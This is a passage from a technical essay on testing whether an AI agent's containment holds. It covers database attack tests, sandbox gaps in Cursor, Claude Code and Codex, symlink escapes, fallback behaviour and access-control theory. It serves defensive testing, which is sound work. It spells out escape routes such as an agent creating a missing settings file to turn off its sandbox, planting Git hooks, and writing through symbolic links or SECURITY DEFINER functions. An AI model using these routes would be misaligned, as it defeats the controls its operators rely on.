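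In the sandbox re-run, 16 attacks ran without being refused, and only the state of the files could show that 5 had an effect and 11 did not. One of the 5 deleted a decoy file outside the agent's workspace without triggering a denial message. Database results can also be ambiguous. If the agent's tool runs an INSERT and then cancels the transaction, the statement may return the success code 00000 although no row remains. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026), a system for testing how messages affect agent safety, therefore scores committed changes along with the permissions that applied, and does not use a language model to decide whether an agent broke a rule.

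A lost connection is harder to interpret. If the connection breaks just after the agent's INSERT succeeds, the helper receives an error even though the row is there. PostgreSQL's list includes a code, 08007, for a transaction whose outcome is unknown. The test checks the rows before the codes, so it would still report the inserted row as a breach.

The administrator's connection must be able to read the change. It should go to the main database, since a standby may lag behind. A team that adapts the test to real tables also needs to consider row security, a PostgreSQL feature that hides some rows from some roles. If it applies to the administrator's role, the test might miss a row the agent added. Turning off the `row_security` setting makes PostgreSQL raise an error instead of returning a filtered result, so the test fails visibly.

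The observer must also be able to identify which change the attack caused. One of the 5 effects in the re-run was uncertain because the agent had created scratch files of its own. The word "attack" in the inserted row avoids that problem here.

A checker can be written correctly and still check for the wrong thing. *SwarmSafe-Delta* compared its checker with a separately written one on 1,200 cases and found no disagreement. It also altered 2,000 records, and the checker rejected every one. The paper treats this as evidence that the program follows its written rules, but no human reviewers confirmed that the rules capture what they should. The database test has the same limit. Even if its comparison is flawless, it covers only the rows of one table, so it would miss a new table created by the agent.

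### Four outcomes and three verdicts

The control can succeed or fail, and so can the attack. The administrator's observation decides both.

| | Attack changes nothing | Attack changes the table |
|---|---|---|
| **Control succeeds** | Pass if the code is 42501, otherwise inconclusive | Fail: containment is broken |
| **Control fails** | Inconclusive | Fail: containment is broken |

The outcome in the bottom right cell can occur if, for example, the owner's insert times out moments before the agent's insert goes through. The team then has a broken control to repair, but the agent has still written a row, so the claim is false. The test therefore runs the attack even when the control fails, and it looks for the attack's row first.

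An inconclusive result must block the release. The company tells its staff and auditors that the agent cannot write, and after an inconclusive test it has no evidence that this is true of the new version. The result should not be recorded as a skipped test, even when the cause looks like a temporary network fault, because pytest, a common program for running Python tests, treats a run with skipped tests as successful. In the code above, both kinds of bad result are failed assertions, and an error during setup also stops the test from passing.

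Blocking changes after inconclusive tests can delay a harmless change when the test database is overloaded. A team can reasonably repeat an inconclusive test automatically a few times, since the fault may clear. It should not automatically repeat a test that finds a breach, because a single unauthorised row refutes the claim. If PostgreSQL refuses a second attempt, that only shows that the breach depends on something the team has not yet identified.

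### Why replaying old runs cannot test enforcement

Many teams already test their agents by replaying traces, which are records of the tools an agent called, the results it received and its final answer. *AgentTrustCI* (Gupta, 2026) presents a framework that checks such traces each time developers build a Java agent. One check looks for forbidden tools and parameters, another examines the order of the calls, and a third compares parts of the answer, such as ticket numbers and quotations, with the tool results.

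Gupta tested the framework on 55 synthetic cases. Thirty contained an injected fault, ten for each of the three checks, and 25 were "passing controls", valid traces that the framework should accept. The three checks together classified all 55 cases correctly. Each check alone classified 35 correctly, because it accepted the 25 valid traces but caught only its own ten faults. Gupta designed the cases to produce this difference and presents the result as coverage of the written suite, not as a measure of accuracy in production.

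In one case, a user asks to search support tickets and the agent closes a ticket instead. The framework rejects the trace because the agent was not allowed to use the tool that closes tickets. This helps find bad decisions by an agent, but it doesn't show whether anything would have stopped the tool from running. During the evaluation, the framework read stored results and called neither a model nor a tool.

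For the reporting agent, this difference could hide a breach indefinitely. Suppose a trace from March contains an INSERT and PostgreSQL's reply, error 42501 (insufficient privilege). In June, somebody gives the agent's role permission to insert rows. A replay in July still passes, as will every later one, because replays use the reply recorded in March and never contact the database.

Gupta recommends capturing new traces from each candidate version of an agent, because a changed agent can pass the stored cases and still behave incorrectly. A new trace can show that the agent tried to insert a row and that the current database rejected the insert. But the reporting agent normally only reads data, so most traces will contain no forbidden attempt and no evidence about the permission.

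A team can turn an old trace into an attack test by reusing the call and discarding the recorded result. If the agent once tried to delete duplicate orders, the team can send the same kind of command to a disposable table through `run_as_agent` and see how PostgreSQL responds now. Past mistakes and incidents are a good source of attacks because an agent has already produced them.

Replay also works well for testing the code that decides the verdict. A team can store a result in which the control succeeded and the attack returned 42P01, then check that the code marks it as inconclusive. Gupta keeps faulty traces for a similar purpose, and a test passes when the framework rejects the faulty trace. Such checks are fast enough to run on every change. Gupta's program took about 0.16 seconds to start, evaluate all 55 cases in six modes and write its reports. Checking the permission itself requires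 a running PostgreSQL server. A team can test the whole setup by deliberately granting the agent INSERT and confirming that the attack test fails.

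## Why do tests on existing files and tables miss real failures?

The attack test above creates a new table on every run. A fixed list of tests, with one attempt for each table and settings file the team knows about, is easier to prepare, but it may miss new ways for the agent to write as the system changes. Three coding agents had a fault of this kind. Each protected a sensitive file or folder if it already existed, but did not stop the agent from creating it if it was missing.

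### Agents that could create what they could not edit

Coding agents often read their settings from files inside the project folder, where they also need to write code. Some of these settings determine which programs the agent starts or how tightly its sandbox restricts it. An agent that can change these settings can widen its own access, so developers try to protect the few files that contain them while leaving the rest of the folder writable.

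Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, let the agent write most project files without asking. It was stricter about dotfiles, whose names begin with a dot and which often hold settings. But versions before 1.3.9 required approval only to edit an existing dotfile, not to create a new one, according to *CVE-2025-54135 Detail* (2025) in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD). One such file, `.cursor/mcp.json`, lists the MCP servers Cursor uses, which are programs that give an agent extra tools. If a project didn't have this file, an attacker could use prompt injection to make the agent create it and so run code on the user's computer. SecurityWeek gives the flaw a severity score of 8.6 out of 10 and credits Aim Labs with finding it.

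Claude Code's sandbox had a similar gap, recorded as CVE-2026-25725 in February 2026. It did not protect a settings file that was absent at startup, so the agent could create the file later. Enforcing a rule in a sandbox, rather than through an approval prompt as Cursor did, does not close this gap if the rule still leaves out files that don't exist yet.

The public history of OpenAI's Codex shows how tests can miss this fault. Change 8088, *feat: if .codex is a sub-folder of a writable root*, made a project's `.codex` folder read-only to the agent. The folder can contain a `config.toml` file that sets the sandbox mode. If an agent changed that setting to `danger-full-access`, it would have full privileges the next time it ran in the project. The new code added `.codex` to the read-only paths only if it found a directory with that name.

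The main test in change 8088 was thorough in other respects. It created a project with a `.codex` directory and a `config.toml`, generated the sandbox rules for macOS, and ran a command under those rules that tried to overwrite the file. It then checked that the command failed with the expected error and left the file's contents unchanged. Another command wrote an ordinary file to the project, which showed that the sandbox did not block everything.

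One of the test's commands tried to add a new Git hook, a script that runs automatically when a user commits code. But the hook would have gone into the existing `.git` directory, which the sandbox had already made read-only. No command tried to create `.codex` itself.

The developers had prepared a second folder without `.git` or `.codex`. The test ran no attack there and only compared the generated rules with an expected text, which made the whole folder writable. The test therefore treated the gap as correct behaviour, and if a developer had closed it, the comparison would have failed until someone changed the expected text.

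*linux sandbox*, an early description of the Linux version, lists `.codex` as protected "when present". The same list covers `.git` both as a directory and as a pointer file, which a comment in the tests of change 8088 had marked as still to do. The developers had therefore considered that protected items could take different forms, but the protection still did not cover a missing `.codex`.

Until change 15067 in March 2026, a Codex agent could create `.codex/config.toml` without the approval that later edits required (rreichel3-oai and Bolin, 2026, *Protect first-time project .codex creation across Linux and macOS sandboxes*). Codex now protects the `.codex` path whether or not anything exists there. On macOS, the sandbox refuses writes to the path and anything beneath it. On Linux, it mounts `/dev/null`, a device that cannot contain files, over the missing path. The developers also added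 a regression test in which a sandboxed command tries to create `.codex` for the first time.

Bolin explains in *permissions: derive config defaults as profiles* (April 2026) that the Linux method of mounting something over a missing path can leave a placeholder visible outside the sandbox. A placeholder called `.git` can change how Git finds repositories. Codex on Linux therefore skips its automatic protection for missing `.git` and `.agents` folders but keeps it for `.codex`. On macOS it protects all three. In a Linux project without a `.git` directory, an agent may be able to create one, including a hook that runs if the user later commits code there. Users can still block this by writing a rule that denies all access to the path.

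### The reporting agent on day 30

On day 0, the company's database has 12 tables. The team tests INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE on each table in a copy of the database, leaving TRUNCATE aside for now. PostgreSQL refuses all 36 attempts with error 42501 (insufficient privilege), and every positive control works.

On day 30, a developer runs a migration, a script that changes the structure of the database. It adds the function that recalculates order totals:

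```sql
CREATE FUNCTION public.recalculate_totals(discount numeric)
RETURNS void
LANGUAGE sql
SECURITY DEFINER      -- run with the owner's permissions
AS $$
    UPDATE public.orders SET total = subtotal * (1 - discount)
$$;
```

The developer wants the shop's own software to call this function during sales. But PostgreSQL's default for new functions lets the reporting agent call it too. If the agent sends `SELECT public.recalculate_totals(1)`, the function sets every order's total to zero.

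The team runs its suite again that evening, and all 36 tests pass. Each result is correct, since the agent's role still has no permission to insert, update or delete rows in any of the 12 tables, but the agent can still change rows in them.

Updating the list of tables wouldn't have helped, because the migration added no table. The team could add a test that calls `recalculate_totals`, but someone would first have to realise that the new function matters for containment. A developer who had realised that would probably have revoked the agent's permission in the same migration.

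A better test creates a function of its own. The version below uses the same connections and helper as the earlier test:

```python
def test_agent_cannot_write_through_a_new_function():
    suffix = uuid4().hex
    table = f"public.attack_test_{suffix}"
    function = f"public.attack_function_{suffix}"

    with psycopg.connect(OWNER, autocommit=True) as owner, \
         psycopg.connect(ADMIN, autocommit=True) as admin:
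        try:
            # 1. The role that runs migrations creates both objects.
            owner.execute(f"CREATE TABLE {table} (note text)")
            owner.execute(f"GRANT SELECT ON {table} TO reporting_agent")
            owner.execute(f"""
                CREATE FUNCTION {function}(text) RETURNS void
                LANGUAGE sql SECURITY DEFINER
                AS $$ INSERT INTO {table} VALUES ($1) $$
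            """)
            # No GRANT or REVOKE on the function: this tests the defaults.

            # 2. Positive control: the owner calls the function.
            with suppress(psycopg.Error):
                owner.execute(f"SELECT {function}('control')")

            # 3. Attack through the agent's own route.
            codes = run_as_agent([
                "SET default_transaction_read_only = off",
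                f"SELECT note FROM {table}",
                f"SELECT {function}('attack')",
            ])

            # 4. Independent observation and verdict.
            rows = [r[0] for r in admin.execute(f"SELECT note FROM {table}")]
            assert "attack" not in rows, "BREACH: the agent wrote a row"
            assert rows == ["control"], "INCONCLUSIVE: the control failed"
            assert codes == ["00000", "00000", "42501"], f"INCONCLUSIVE: {codes}"
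        finally:
            owner.execute(f"DROP FUNCTION IF EXISTS {function}(text)")
            owner.execute(f"DROP TABLE IF EXISTS {table}")
```

Here the agent's SELECT also shows that it can use the schema. Without that access, the function call would return 42501 regardless of the function's own permissions.

With PostgreSQL's default settings, this test fails on day 0, a month before the migration. The database contains no dangerous function yet, but the agent could call one as soon as somebody created it. The team can therefore correct the default before it affects real orders.

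The team needs to test existing functions as well as new ones. If it corrected the default on day 31, the new default would not apply to `recalculate_totals`, which already exists, so the agent could still call it. The test with a new function would pass, and only a test that called the existing function would reveal the problem. The team also has to revoke the permission on its existing functions.

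### Why a revocation in one schema has no effect

The team might try to correct the default for the schema that holds its functions:

```sql
ALTER DEFAULT PRIVILEGES IN SCHEMA public
    REVOKE EXECUTE ON FUNCTIONS FROM PUBLIC;
```

Lower-case `public` names a schema, while PUBLIC in capitals means all roles. PostgreSQL accepts the command without an error, but the test still fails. PostgreSQL's documentation gives a nearly identical command as an example of one that has no effect.

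The reason is that PostgreSQL adds the defaults for a schema to the global ones. Let G(r) be the global default permissions for functions that role r creates, and let L(r, s) be the additional defaults for functions that r creates in schema s. A new function then starts with

*G(r) ∪ L(r, s).*

The permission for all roles to execute functions is in G(r). The command above revokes it only from L(r, s), which never contained it, so the union stays the same. A revocation for one schema can only undo an earlier grant for that schema.

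Users have run into this rule repeatedly. In the mailing-list thread *Understanding ALTER DEFAULT PRIVILEGES Behavior in PostgreSQL*, Vatsa (2025) asked why the command had not worked and how to keep other roles from using new functions in a protected schema. Vatsa already knew that revoking the permission on all functions in a schema would miss any function created afterwards.

Another user, Johnston, demonstrated both effects with a short script in *Alter Default Privileges Does Not Work For Functions*. The script revoked the default for one schema, created a function there, switched to a role with no special permissions and called the function. The call succeeded. After Johnston revoked the permission on all existing functions in the schema, the same call failed. Tom Lane replied by pointing to the passage in the manual about how defaults combine. The script is close to an attack test,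 and its first call showed that the role still had access even though the ALTER command had succeeded.

The revocation works if the team leaves out the schema and names the role that creates the functions:

```sql
ALTER DEFAULT PRIVILEGES FOR ROLE app_owner
    REVOKE EXECUTE ON FUNCTIONS FROM PUBLIC;
```

This rule covers every function that `app_owner` later creates in the current database. It doesn't cover functions that other roles create, even members of `app_owner`. If a developer runs the migration under a personal role, PostgreSQL applies that role's defaults, and the agent can call the new function. The team should run the test once for each role that might create functions.

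The correction also removes the shop software's automatic permission to call new functions. Developers will have to grant it explicitly and will sometimes forget, but the software will then fail with an error that somebody is likely to report.

### Listed items and rules for future ones

The database and the coding agents failed for the same general reason. A protection can apply to a fixed list of existing items, or it can follow a rule that also covers items added later. People often describe both in the same words. "The agent cannot call our functions" could refer to the functions in the database today or to every function the company will ever have.

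The same setting can produce a rule on one operating system and a list of files on another. In April 2026, Codex change 18096 let users block an agent's commands from reading files that match a pattern, such as files with names ending in `.env`, which often hold passwords. On macOS, Codex passes the pattern to the sandbox as a rule. On Linux, it searches for matching files while it builds the sandbox and hides the ones it finds. A matching file that appears after the search is not hidden until Codex next builds a sandbox.

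| Protection | What it covers | What happens to a new item |
|---|---|---|
| Read permission on 12 named tables | Those 12 tables | The agent has no access to a new table |
| Revoking EXECUTE on all functions in a schema | Functions that exist at that moment | The agent can call a new function |
| Revoking the default for `app_owner` | Functions that `app_owner` creates later | The agent can call a new function only if another role created it |
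| Codex after change 8088 | An existing `.codex` directory | The agent can create `.codex` |
| Codex after change 15067 | The path `.codex`, whether or not it exists | The sandbox refuses to create it |
| Codex's blocked patterns on Linux | Matching files found when Codex builds the sandbox | The agent's command can read a file added after that |

A list of prohibitions is risky because anything missing from it is allowed. The agent's read permissions are a list of what is allowed, so if someone forgets to update it, the agent cannot read a new table, and a member of staff will complain. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended in their 1975 tutorial that systems base access on explicit permission and refuse everything else. PostgreSQL does this for tables but not for functions, which helps explain why 36 refusals on tables looked like good evidence about writing in general.

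Rules for future items can also have errors, as the revocation limited to one schema shows. Reading a rule may not reveal its errors, but creating an item the rule should cover will. The test should create the item the way the company normally does, because the rule may depend on who creates it, where, or when. A test suite can create many such items automatically.

### A model in which objects can be created

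In the 1970s, computer scientists were already studying permissions in systems that create new objects. *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) represents a system's permissions as a matrix P. Each row belongs to a subject, such as a running program or a database role, and each column to an object, such as a file or a table. Subjects also count as objects. The cell P[s, o] contains the rights, from a finite set R, that subject s has over object o.

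Commands change the matrix. A command can first check whether certain rights are present in certain cells. If they are, it carries out a fixed sequence of steps, with no loops or branches. Each step enters a right into a cell, deletes a right, creates a subject or an object, or destroys one. A program creates a file with this command:

```text
command CREATE(process, file)
    create object file
    enter own into (process, file)
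end
```

In one of the paper's examples, the system starts with two programs, Sam and Joe, and no files. The matrix has two rows and two columns, and all four cells are empty. Sam creates two files, Code and Data, and then gives Joe the right to execute Code and to read Data. After these four commands, the matrix has two more columns, and Joe has a right in each of them. The four original cells are still empty, so a test suite that checked only those cells every night would report no change.

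The day-30 migration fits the same model with one adjustment. A command has a fixed number of parameters, while the number of subjects has no limit, so no single command can give a right to every subject. Harrison and colleagues meet this problem when they model Unix files that anyone may read. Their solution is to treat the file as a subject as well and to store a special right, "anyone can read", in the cell where the file's own row and column meet. The same method works for PostgreSQL functions:

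```text
command CREATE_FUNCTION(creator, f)
    create subject f
    enter own into (creator, f)
    enter anyone-execute into (f, f)
end

command CALL(caller, f, owner, table)
    if anyone-execute in (f, f) and
       own in (owner, f) and
       write in (owner, table)
    then
       enter write into (caller, table)
       delete write from (caller, table)
end
```

CALL gives the caller the right to write and immediately removes it, so the matrix looks the same before and after. Harrison and colleagues use this pattern for a program that reads a file through another program's access, and they point out that such a command still matters because the subject briefly has the right. The model gives the agent slightly more power than it would really have, since a real function lets its caller make only the changes written in it.

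In this model, the company's 36 tests check for three rights in 12 cells of the agent's row. None of these rights appears in those cells before or after the migration. The relevant new entry is in the function's own cell, which did not exist on day 0.

### Can anyone calculate whether a right will leak?

If testing today's cells isn't enough, the team might try to calculate from the commands whether the agent could ever obtain the right to write. Harrison and colleagues call this the safety problem. A command leaks a right if one of its steps adds the right to a cell that didn't contain it just before that step. A system is safe for that right if no sequence of commands starting from the current matrix can leak it. CALL can therefore leak the right to write, even though it then removes that right.

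Harrison and colleagues proved that the safety problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system of this kind. *Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security* (2026) summarises the proof. The proof uses the matrix to simulate a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape. Subjects represent the tape's cells, rights represent the symbols and the machine's state, and commands carry out its steps. The designer can arrange for a particular right to appear only if the machine halts. An algorithm that could always predict whether the right will appear could therefore also predict whether any program will halt, which mathematicians have known since the 1930s is impossible.

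The proof depends on being able to create new subjects, because the simulated tape has to grow. If nobody can create anything, the matrix has a fixed size and only finitely many possible contents. With |S| subjects, |O| objects and |R| rights, there are at most

*2^(|S| × |O| × |R|)*

different matrices. For five roles, 12 tables and three rights, that is 2^(5 × 17 × 3) = 2^255, since the roles also count as objects. No computer could list them all, but the problem is decidable in principle because a search would eventually end.

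When creation is allowed, a program can eventually find any leak that exists by trying every sequence of one command, then every sequence of two, and so on. If no leak exists, the program may run forever without establishing that. *Towards a Uniform Framework for Dynamic Analysis of Access Control Models* (2017) describes analysis tools that therefore search for sequences likely to put the right into a new cell. Attack tests can likewise find a leak but cannot prove that none exists.

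#### Cases with an answer

Harrison and colleagues found that an algorithm does exist for one restricted class of systems, which they call mono-operational. Each command in such a system performs only one step, so it can create an object or enter a right, but not both. New objects therefore start out indistinguishable from one another, and according to the original proof, an analysis needs to consider the creation of only one new subject.

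The proof contained an error that several textbooks repeated. Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, showed that the proof wrongly ignored commands that delete rights. These commands can matter because deleting a right and entering it again counts as a leak under the 1976 definition. Tripunitara and Li repaired the proof and confirmed the original result that the problem is NP-complete for these systems, so it is decidable, but nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case. They also considered a definition that they think Harrison and colleagues probably intended, under which a right leaks if it can appear in a cell that lacked it at the start. The problem is undecidable in general under that definition too.

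Harrison and colleagues admitted that mono-operational systems are not very realistic. Even their own CREATE command takes two steps, creating a file and making the creator its owner. Similarly, a single PostgreSQL command creates a function and gives everyone permission to call it, which caused the trouble on day 30. But the restriction is still in use. *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* (2025), which studies a newer way of describing permissions, makes a similar assumption for its main result.

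Other models limit how rights can spread so that the question can be answered. The take-grant model has only four rules, which let subjects take rights, grant them, create objects and remove rights. An algorithm can decide the question for this model in time proportional to the size of the system.

Languages for writing AI agent rules have the same kind of boundary. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) examines policies that track an agent's past actions and block certain next steps. If a policy can use two counters, raise and lower each of them, and check whether either is zero, then no algorithm can decide for every such policy whether it ever forbids anything. The paper also identifies a more limited language in which the counters can only go up and the question is decidable. That language can still express useful rules, such as requiring a login before access or capping the total amount sent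 to each recipient.

#### What undecidability leaves open

The 1976 result does not rule out proving that a particular system is safe. Harrison and colleagues compare it with a result about programming languages. No algorithm can decide for every grammar of a certain type whether it is ambiguous, but people can write a grammar for one language and prove that it is unambiguous. *Weird Machines in Transport Layer Security* adds, citing a textbook by Bishop, that the 1976 proof used a deliberately artificial construction and required conditions that are impractical in real systems.

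Tripunitara and Li give an example of a system that is easy to analyse even though it can create objects without limit. At the start, one user owns one file. Six commands let users create and destroy subjects and files, transfer ownership, and grant the right to read. A user must already have the read right to grant it. Nobody has it at the start, and no other command gives it to anyone, so nobody can ever obtain it. This argument covers every file that anyone will ever create, which no set of tests could do.

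The company could try a similar argument for the reporting agent, but it must first decide whose commands to include. If it includes developers who can grant any permission, the right can leak because a developer could grant it to the agent. If it includes only commands that the agent can run, the proof may succeed on day 0 without covering the migration on day 30. The argument is useful only if it also specifies which changes developers may make, for example that they create functions only as `app_owner` and never grant the agent permission to call them.

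An argument about the matrix also depends on the software enforcing the matrix. A model of Codex before March 2026 that gave the agent no right to write to `.codex` would have been safe, but the real sandbox applied that restriction only if the directory already existed. Running a sandboxed command that tried to create the directory would have exposed the difference.

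## How can a suite try objects and conditions nobody listed?

A team can generate the objects for its attack tests instead of choosing each one. In property-based testing, a developer writes a rule that should hold for every input, and a library produces random inputs to look for one that breaks it. QuickCheck, a Haskell library, popularised the method, and Hypothesis is a similar library for Python.

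The test that creates a function and has the agent call it already checks a suitable rule, that the agent's call must not add a row. But it tries only one function, in one schema and under one role. Hypothesis could vary the schema, the arguments and the role that creates the function, while the positive control, the attack and the administrator's check stay the same. If the team had corrected the default permissions for `app_owner` but forgotten a developer's personal role, the test would fail once Hypothesis tried that role.

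By default, Hypothesis stops after 100 inputs if none of them breaks the rule. If one does, Hypothesis shrinks it by trying simpler versions and keeping the simplest one that still fails. The first failure might involve a function with four arguments in an oddly named schema. After shrinking, the report might show a one-argument function in the ordinary schema, created under the personal role, so the developer could see that only the role mattered.

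The team must also be able to repeat a failure. A random number generator starts from a number called a seed, and the same seed normally produces the same inputs. The team should save the seed, but it may stop working when the code changes. Hypothesis can derive a seed from the test itself, but the inputs stay the same only until someone updates the library, Python or the test. The library also stores failures, but according to Hypothesis' *Replaying failed tests*, an upgrade may invalidate them, so developers should write into the test any input that must always run. After a breach, the team should therefore turn the shrunk input into a permanent attack test.

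### Sequences of steps

Some faults appear only after several steps. To trigger the first-creation fault in Codex, for example, the agent had to create a settings file that took effect the next time it ran. In *getting from tested to battle tested*, the trading firm Jane Street describes using QuickCheck to feed randomly ordered events into a simulation. Hypothesis offers something similar called stateful testing, in which the developer defines the possible steps and the library chooses their order and arguments.

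This pseudocode tests the claim that the reporting agent cannot write outside its scratch directory:

```text
start:
    build a disposable machine with production settings and fake files
    pool = paths inside and outside scratch, some of which do not exist
    expected = administrator's snapshot of everything outside scratch

up to 50 times, choose a step and draw paths P and Q from the pool:
    agent:     create a file or folder at P
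    agent:     rename P to Q
    agent:     make a symbolic link at P that points to Q
    agent:     write to P                               # the attack
    operator:  add or delete a file outside scratch, then update expected
    operator:  restart the agent's environment

after every step:
    administrator's snapshot must equal expected        # else BREACH

at the end:
    the agent writes a new file in scratch
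    the administrator must see that file                # else INCONCLUSIVE
```

A symbolic link is a file system entry that redirects to another path. The pool should be small and include nested paths, such as `scratch/a` and `scratch/a/b`, so that later steps often return to something an earlier step changed. Hypothesis' *Stateful tests* recommends keeping generated values in a shared collection, called a bundle, for the same reason. The check after every step, called an invariant, also detects when the agent changes a file in one step and restores it in another.

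Suppose the agent's file tool accepts any path that begins with `scratch/`. A random run of 31 steps might end in a breach, which Hypothesis could shrink to two:

```text
agent:     make a symbolic link at scratch/a that points to /srv/templates
agent:     write to scratch/a/b
```

The second path begins with `scratch/`, but the file ends up among the company's report templates. Anthropic warns developers in its account of Claude Cowork that a program has to resolve symbolic links before it checks whether a path is allowed, because otherwise a link inside an authorised folder can lead outside it.

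The snapshot will need some exceptions, because logs and temporary files change during normal operation. The list of exceptions should be short, because the test can't detect a write to an excluded path. The test also picks randomly only from the steps in its program, so it would never try a hard link (a second name for the same file) unless somebody added that step, although an AI attacker might think of it.

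### Listing what the agent can reach today

Generated objects show how the system treats new things, but the team also needs to know what already exists. A test can ask the running system for a list of everything the agent can reach and compare it with a list of declared expectations. If an item has no expectation, the build fails. This test does so for database functions:

```python
def test_every_callable_function_has_an_expectation():
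    with psycopg.connect(ADMIN) as admin:
        found = {row[0] for row in admin.execute("""
            SELECT p.oid::regprocedure::text
            FROM pg_proc p
            JOIN pg_namespace n ON n.oid = p.pronamespace
            WHERE n.nspname NOT IN ('pg_catalog', 'information_schema')
              AND has_schema_privilege('reporting_agent', n.oid, 'USAGE')
              AND has_function_privilege('reporting_agent', p.oid, 'EXECUTE')
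        """)}
    undeclared = found - EXPECTED_FUNCTIONS
    assert not undeclared, f"UNDECLARED: {sorted(undeclared)}"
```

On day 30, when the migration adds `recalculate_totals`, this test fails and prints the function's name, even if nobody realised beforehand that the function mattered. The developer can revoke the agent's permission, or declare that the agent may call the function and explain why that is safe. The test works whichever role created the function, so it also covers roles the team forgot when it corrected the defaults.

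The query skips PostgreSQL's built-in functions, which number in the thousands. Some of these can write, including those that reset sequences, so the team should keep a separate list of them for each PostgreSQL version. The test should also fail if the results omit a function the agent is known to be able to call. Otherwise it would pass if run against an empty database.

The team can list tables in the same way. For tools, it should use the list that the harness gives the model. For mounts (the folders and devices attached to a file system), it should read the list from inside the agent's environment, because a sandbox's mounts can differ from the host's. The team might expect only the scratch directory to be writable.

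Developers may add declarations just to make the build pass. The team can discourage this by requiring every declaration to name an attack test and having someone other than the change's author review it. A declaration such as "all functions in this schema are safe" would defeat the purpose, because it would cover `recalculate_totals` before anyone had seen it.

#### Tools that a remote server adds later

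Agents often get tools from MCP servers that other companies run. Anthropic points out that a team can read a locally installed tool's code and pin its version, whereas a remote tool can change at any time after the team approves it. The original decision to trust it may then no longer apply.

The company might connect the reporting agent to a charting service that offers one tool, `draw_chart`. Two months later, the service adds `publish_chart`, which puts a chart on a public web page. The agent can now send customer data to the internet, even though the company's code and database haven't changed. A test that lists the tools through the harness and compares them with the declared tools would find `publish_chart` and fail. The harness should make the same comparison each time it connects and withhold any undeclared tool from the model, because the service could add one between builds.

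The service could also change what `draw_chart` does. The team can record a hash, a short fingerprint, of each tool's description and inputs, and fail the build when the hash changes. This won't catch a change in the server's behaviour if the description and inputs stay the same. For remote tools that aren't in its reviewed directory, Anthropic advises testing with fake data first, in an environment where a malicious tool can do little damage. A team could repeat this test regularly with a distinctive fake customer record, then check whether the record turns up anywhere the team can observe. The test could not rule out a private copy on the service's own machines.

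### Conditions worth varying

The same attack can succeed or fail depending on the circumstances. Pony's *Improving Runtime Test Coverage* (2026) describes how the developers of a programming language ran into this problem with their stress tests. One fixed setup exercised only one path through the software. They now randomise both the workload and the settings of the system underneath, such as the number of threads. For an agent, the steps it takes are the workload, and these conditions are worth varying underneath:

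| Condition | Values | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Absent, present, symbolic link | A rule covers only files that exist, or checks the link instead of its destination |
| Start | First start, restart, restart after an upgrade | A setting the agent changed takes effect at the next start |
| Operating system | Linux, macOS, Windows | A different mechanism enforces the same setting |
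| Sandbox component | Current, old, missing | The program switches to a weaker mechanism, or to none |

Operating systems can differ more than a settings file suggests. When OpenAI's engineers first built a Codex sandbox for Windows, they wanted it to work without administrator rights, which ruled out the Windows firewall. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that they instead set environment variables that sent network traffic to a dead address and made Git's connections fail. This stopped many ordinary tools, but a program could ignore the variables and open its own connection. A test that tried to download something with Git would have passed despite this gap, but one that opened a connection directly would have exposed it. The current version asks for administrator rights at setup and runs commands as a separate Windows user whose traffic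 the firewall can block.

### Fallbacks and failing closed

When part of a sandbox is missing or broken, a program can refuse to run, switch to an equally protective mechanism, or continue with less protection. Codex has done all three on Linux.

In January 2026, the Linux sandbox in OpenAI's Codex had two layers. Landlock, a Linux kernel feature, limited writes to the project folder and any other folders the user had made writable. Within those folders, read-only mounts protected `.git` and, if it existed, `.codex`, according to the January version of the sandbox's README, *codex-linux-sandbox*. To set up the mounts, Codex used a user namespace, a Linux feature that lets an ordinary program create a restricted environment without administrator rights. Some systems don't let ordinary programs use this feature.

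Change 9250, which viyatb-oai described in *fix* (2026), was meant to keep Codex working on those systems. According to the description, if the system denied the namespace, Codex would skip the read-only mounts, report success and apply Landlock alone. The agent still couldn't write outside the writable folders, but without the mounts it could presumably add a Git hook or edit the file that sets its sandbox mode.

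The patch added four tests, none of which denied user namespaces. One checked that setup stops with an error if a path it should protect is missing, so Codex was supposed to fail closed in that case. The patch contains no code for the namespace fallback, which may already have been in place. The only way to be sure what Codex did on a system that denies user namespaces would have been to run it there and attempt the writes.

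The January README included commands that could have done this. They try to write to three places in `.git` and one in `.codex`, and then create an ordinary file as a positive control. But the `.codex` write fails as expected even when that folder is missing, because the shell cannot create a file in a nonexistent folder.

In March, Codex made bubblewrap its default sandbox on Linux. Bubblewrap is a separate program that builds restricted environments, and many Linux distributions offer it as a package. The April version of OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* documents what happens in each state:

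| State of bubblewrap | What Codex does |
|---|---|
| Installed and recent | Uses it |
| Installed but lacking an option Codex needs | Uses it in a compatibility mode |
| Missing | Uses a bundled copy and warns the user at startup |
| Unable to create user namespaces | Warns the user at startup that there is a problem |

Codex looks for bubblewrap only outside the current working directory, because an agent could put a program with the same name in that directory and Codex might use it to build the next sandbox. Codex also rejects commands that need bubblewrap on WSL1, an older system for running Linux programs on Windows, because WSL1 cannot create the necessary namespaces.

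These fallbacks can change quickly. According to OpenAI's change log, sandboxed commands failed until 23 March 2026 if the installed bubblewrap was too old. That day, Codex switched to using its bundled copy instead. Two days later, it returned to the installed version, in compatibility mode, because on some systems the distribution's package also provides the security policy that permits user namespaces. A team that tested an old version of bubblewrap only once, on 24 March, would have tested behaviour that changed the next day.

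#### What to require in every condition

An operator can write one rule for all of these states. For every condition c:

*if the agent starts under c, the protection works under c.*

An agent that never starts would satisfy this rule, so the operator also needs a list of supported conditions in which the agent must start. On a system without user namespaces, the test passes if the agent refuses to start for that reason, or if it starts and the sandbox blocks the attack. The fallback described in change 9250 would fail the test, because the agent would start without some of its protection.

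Some steps are safe to skip because they only grant permissions. For example, Codex used to stop if its settings listed a writable folder that did not exist, which happened when people shared settings between Windows and Linux. Since March it has skipped the missing folder, which only reduces what the agent can do. Skipping a read-only mount is dangerous because it leaves out a restriction and lets the agent do more.

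Other fallbacks keep the protection intact. To hide files such as `.env` on Linux, Codex first has to find them. If its preferred search program is missing, it uses a built-in search that does the same job. If the program is present but fails, Codex does not build the sandbox, since some of the files might otherwise stay readable.

#### The cost of refusing

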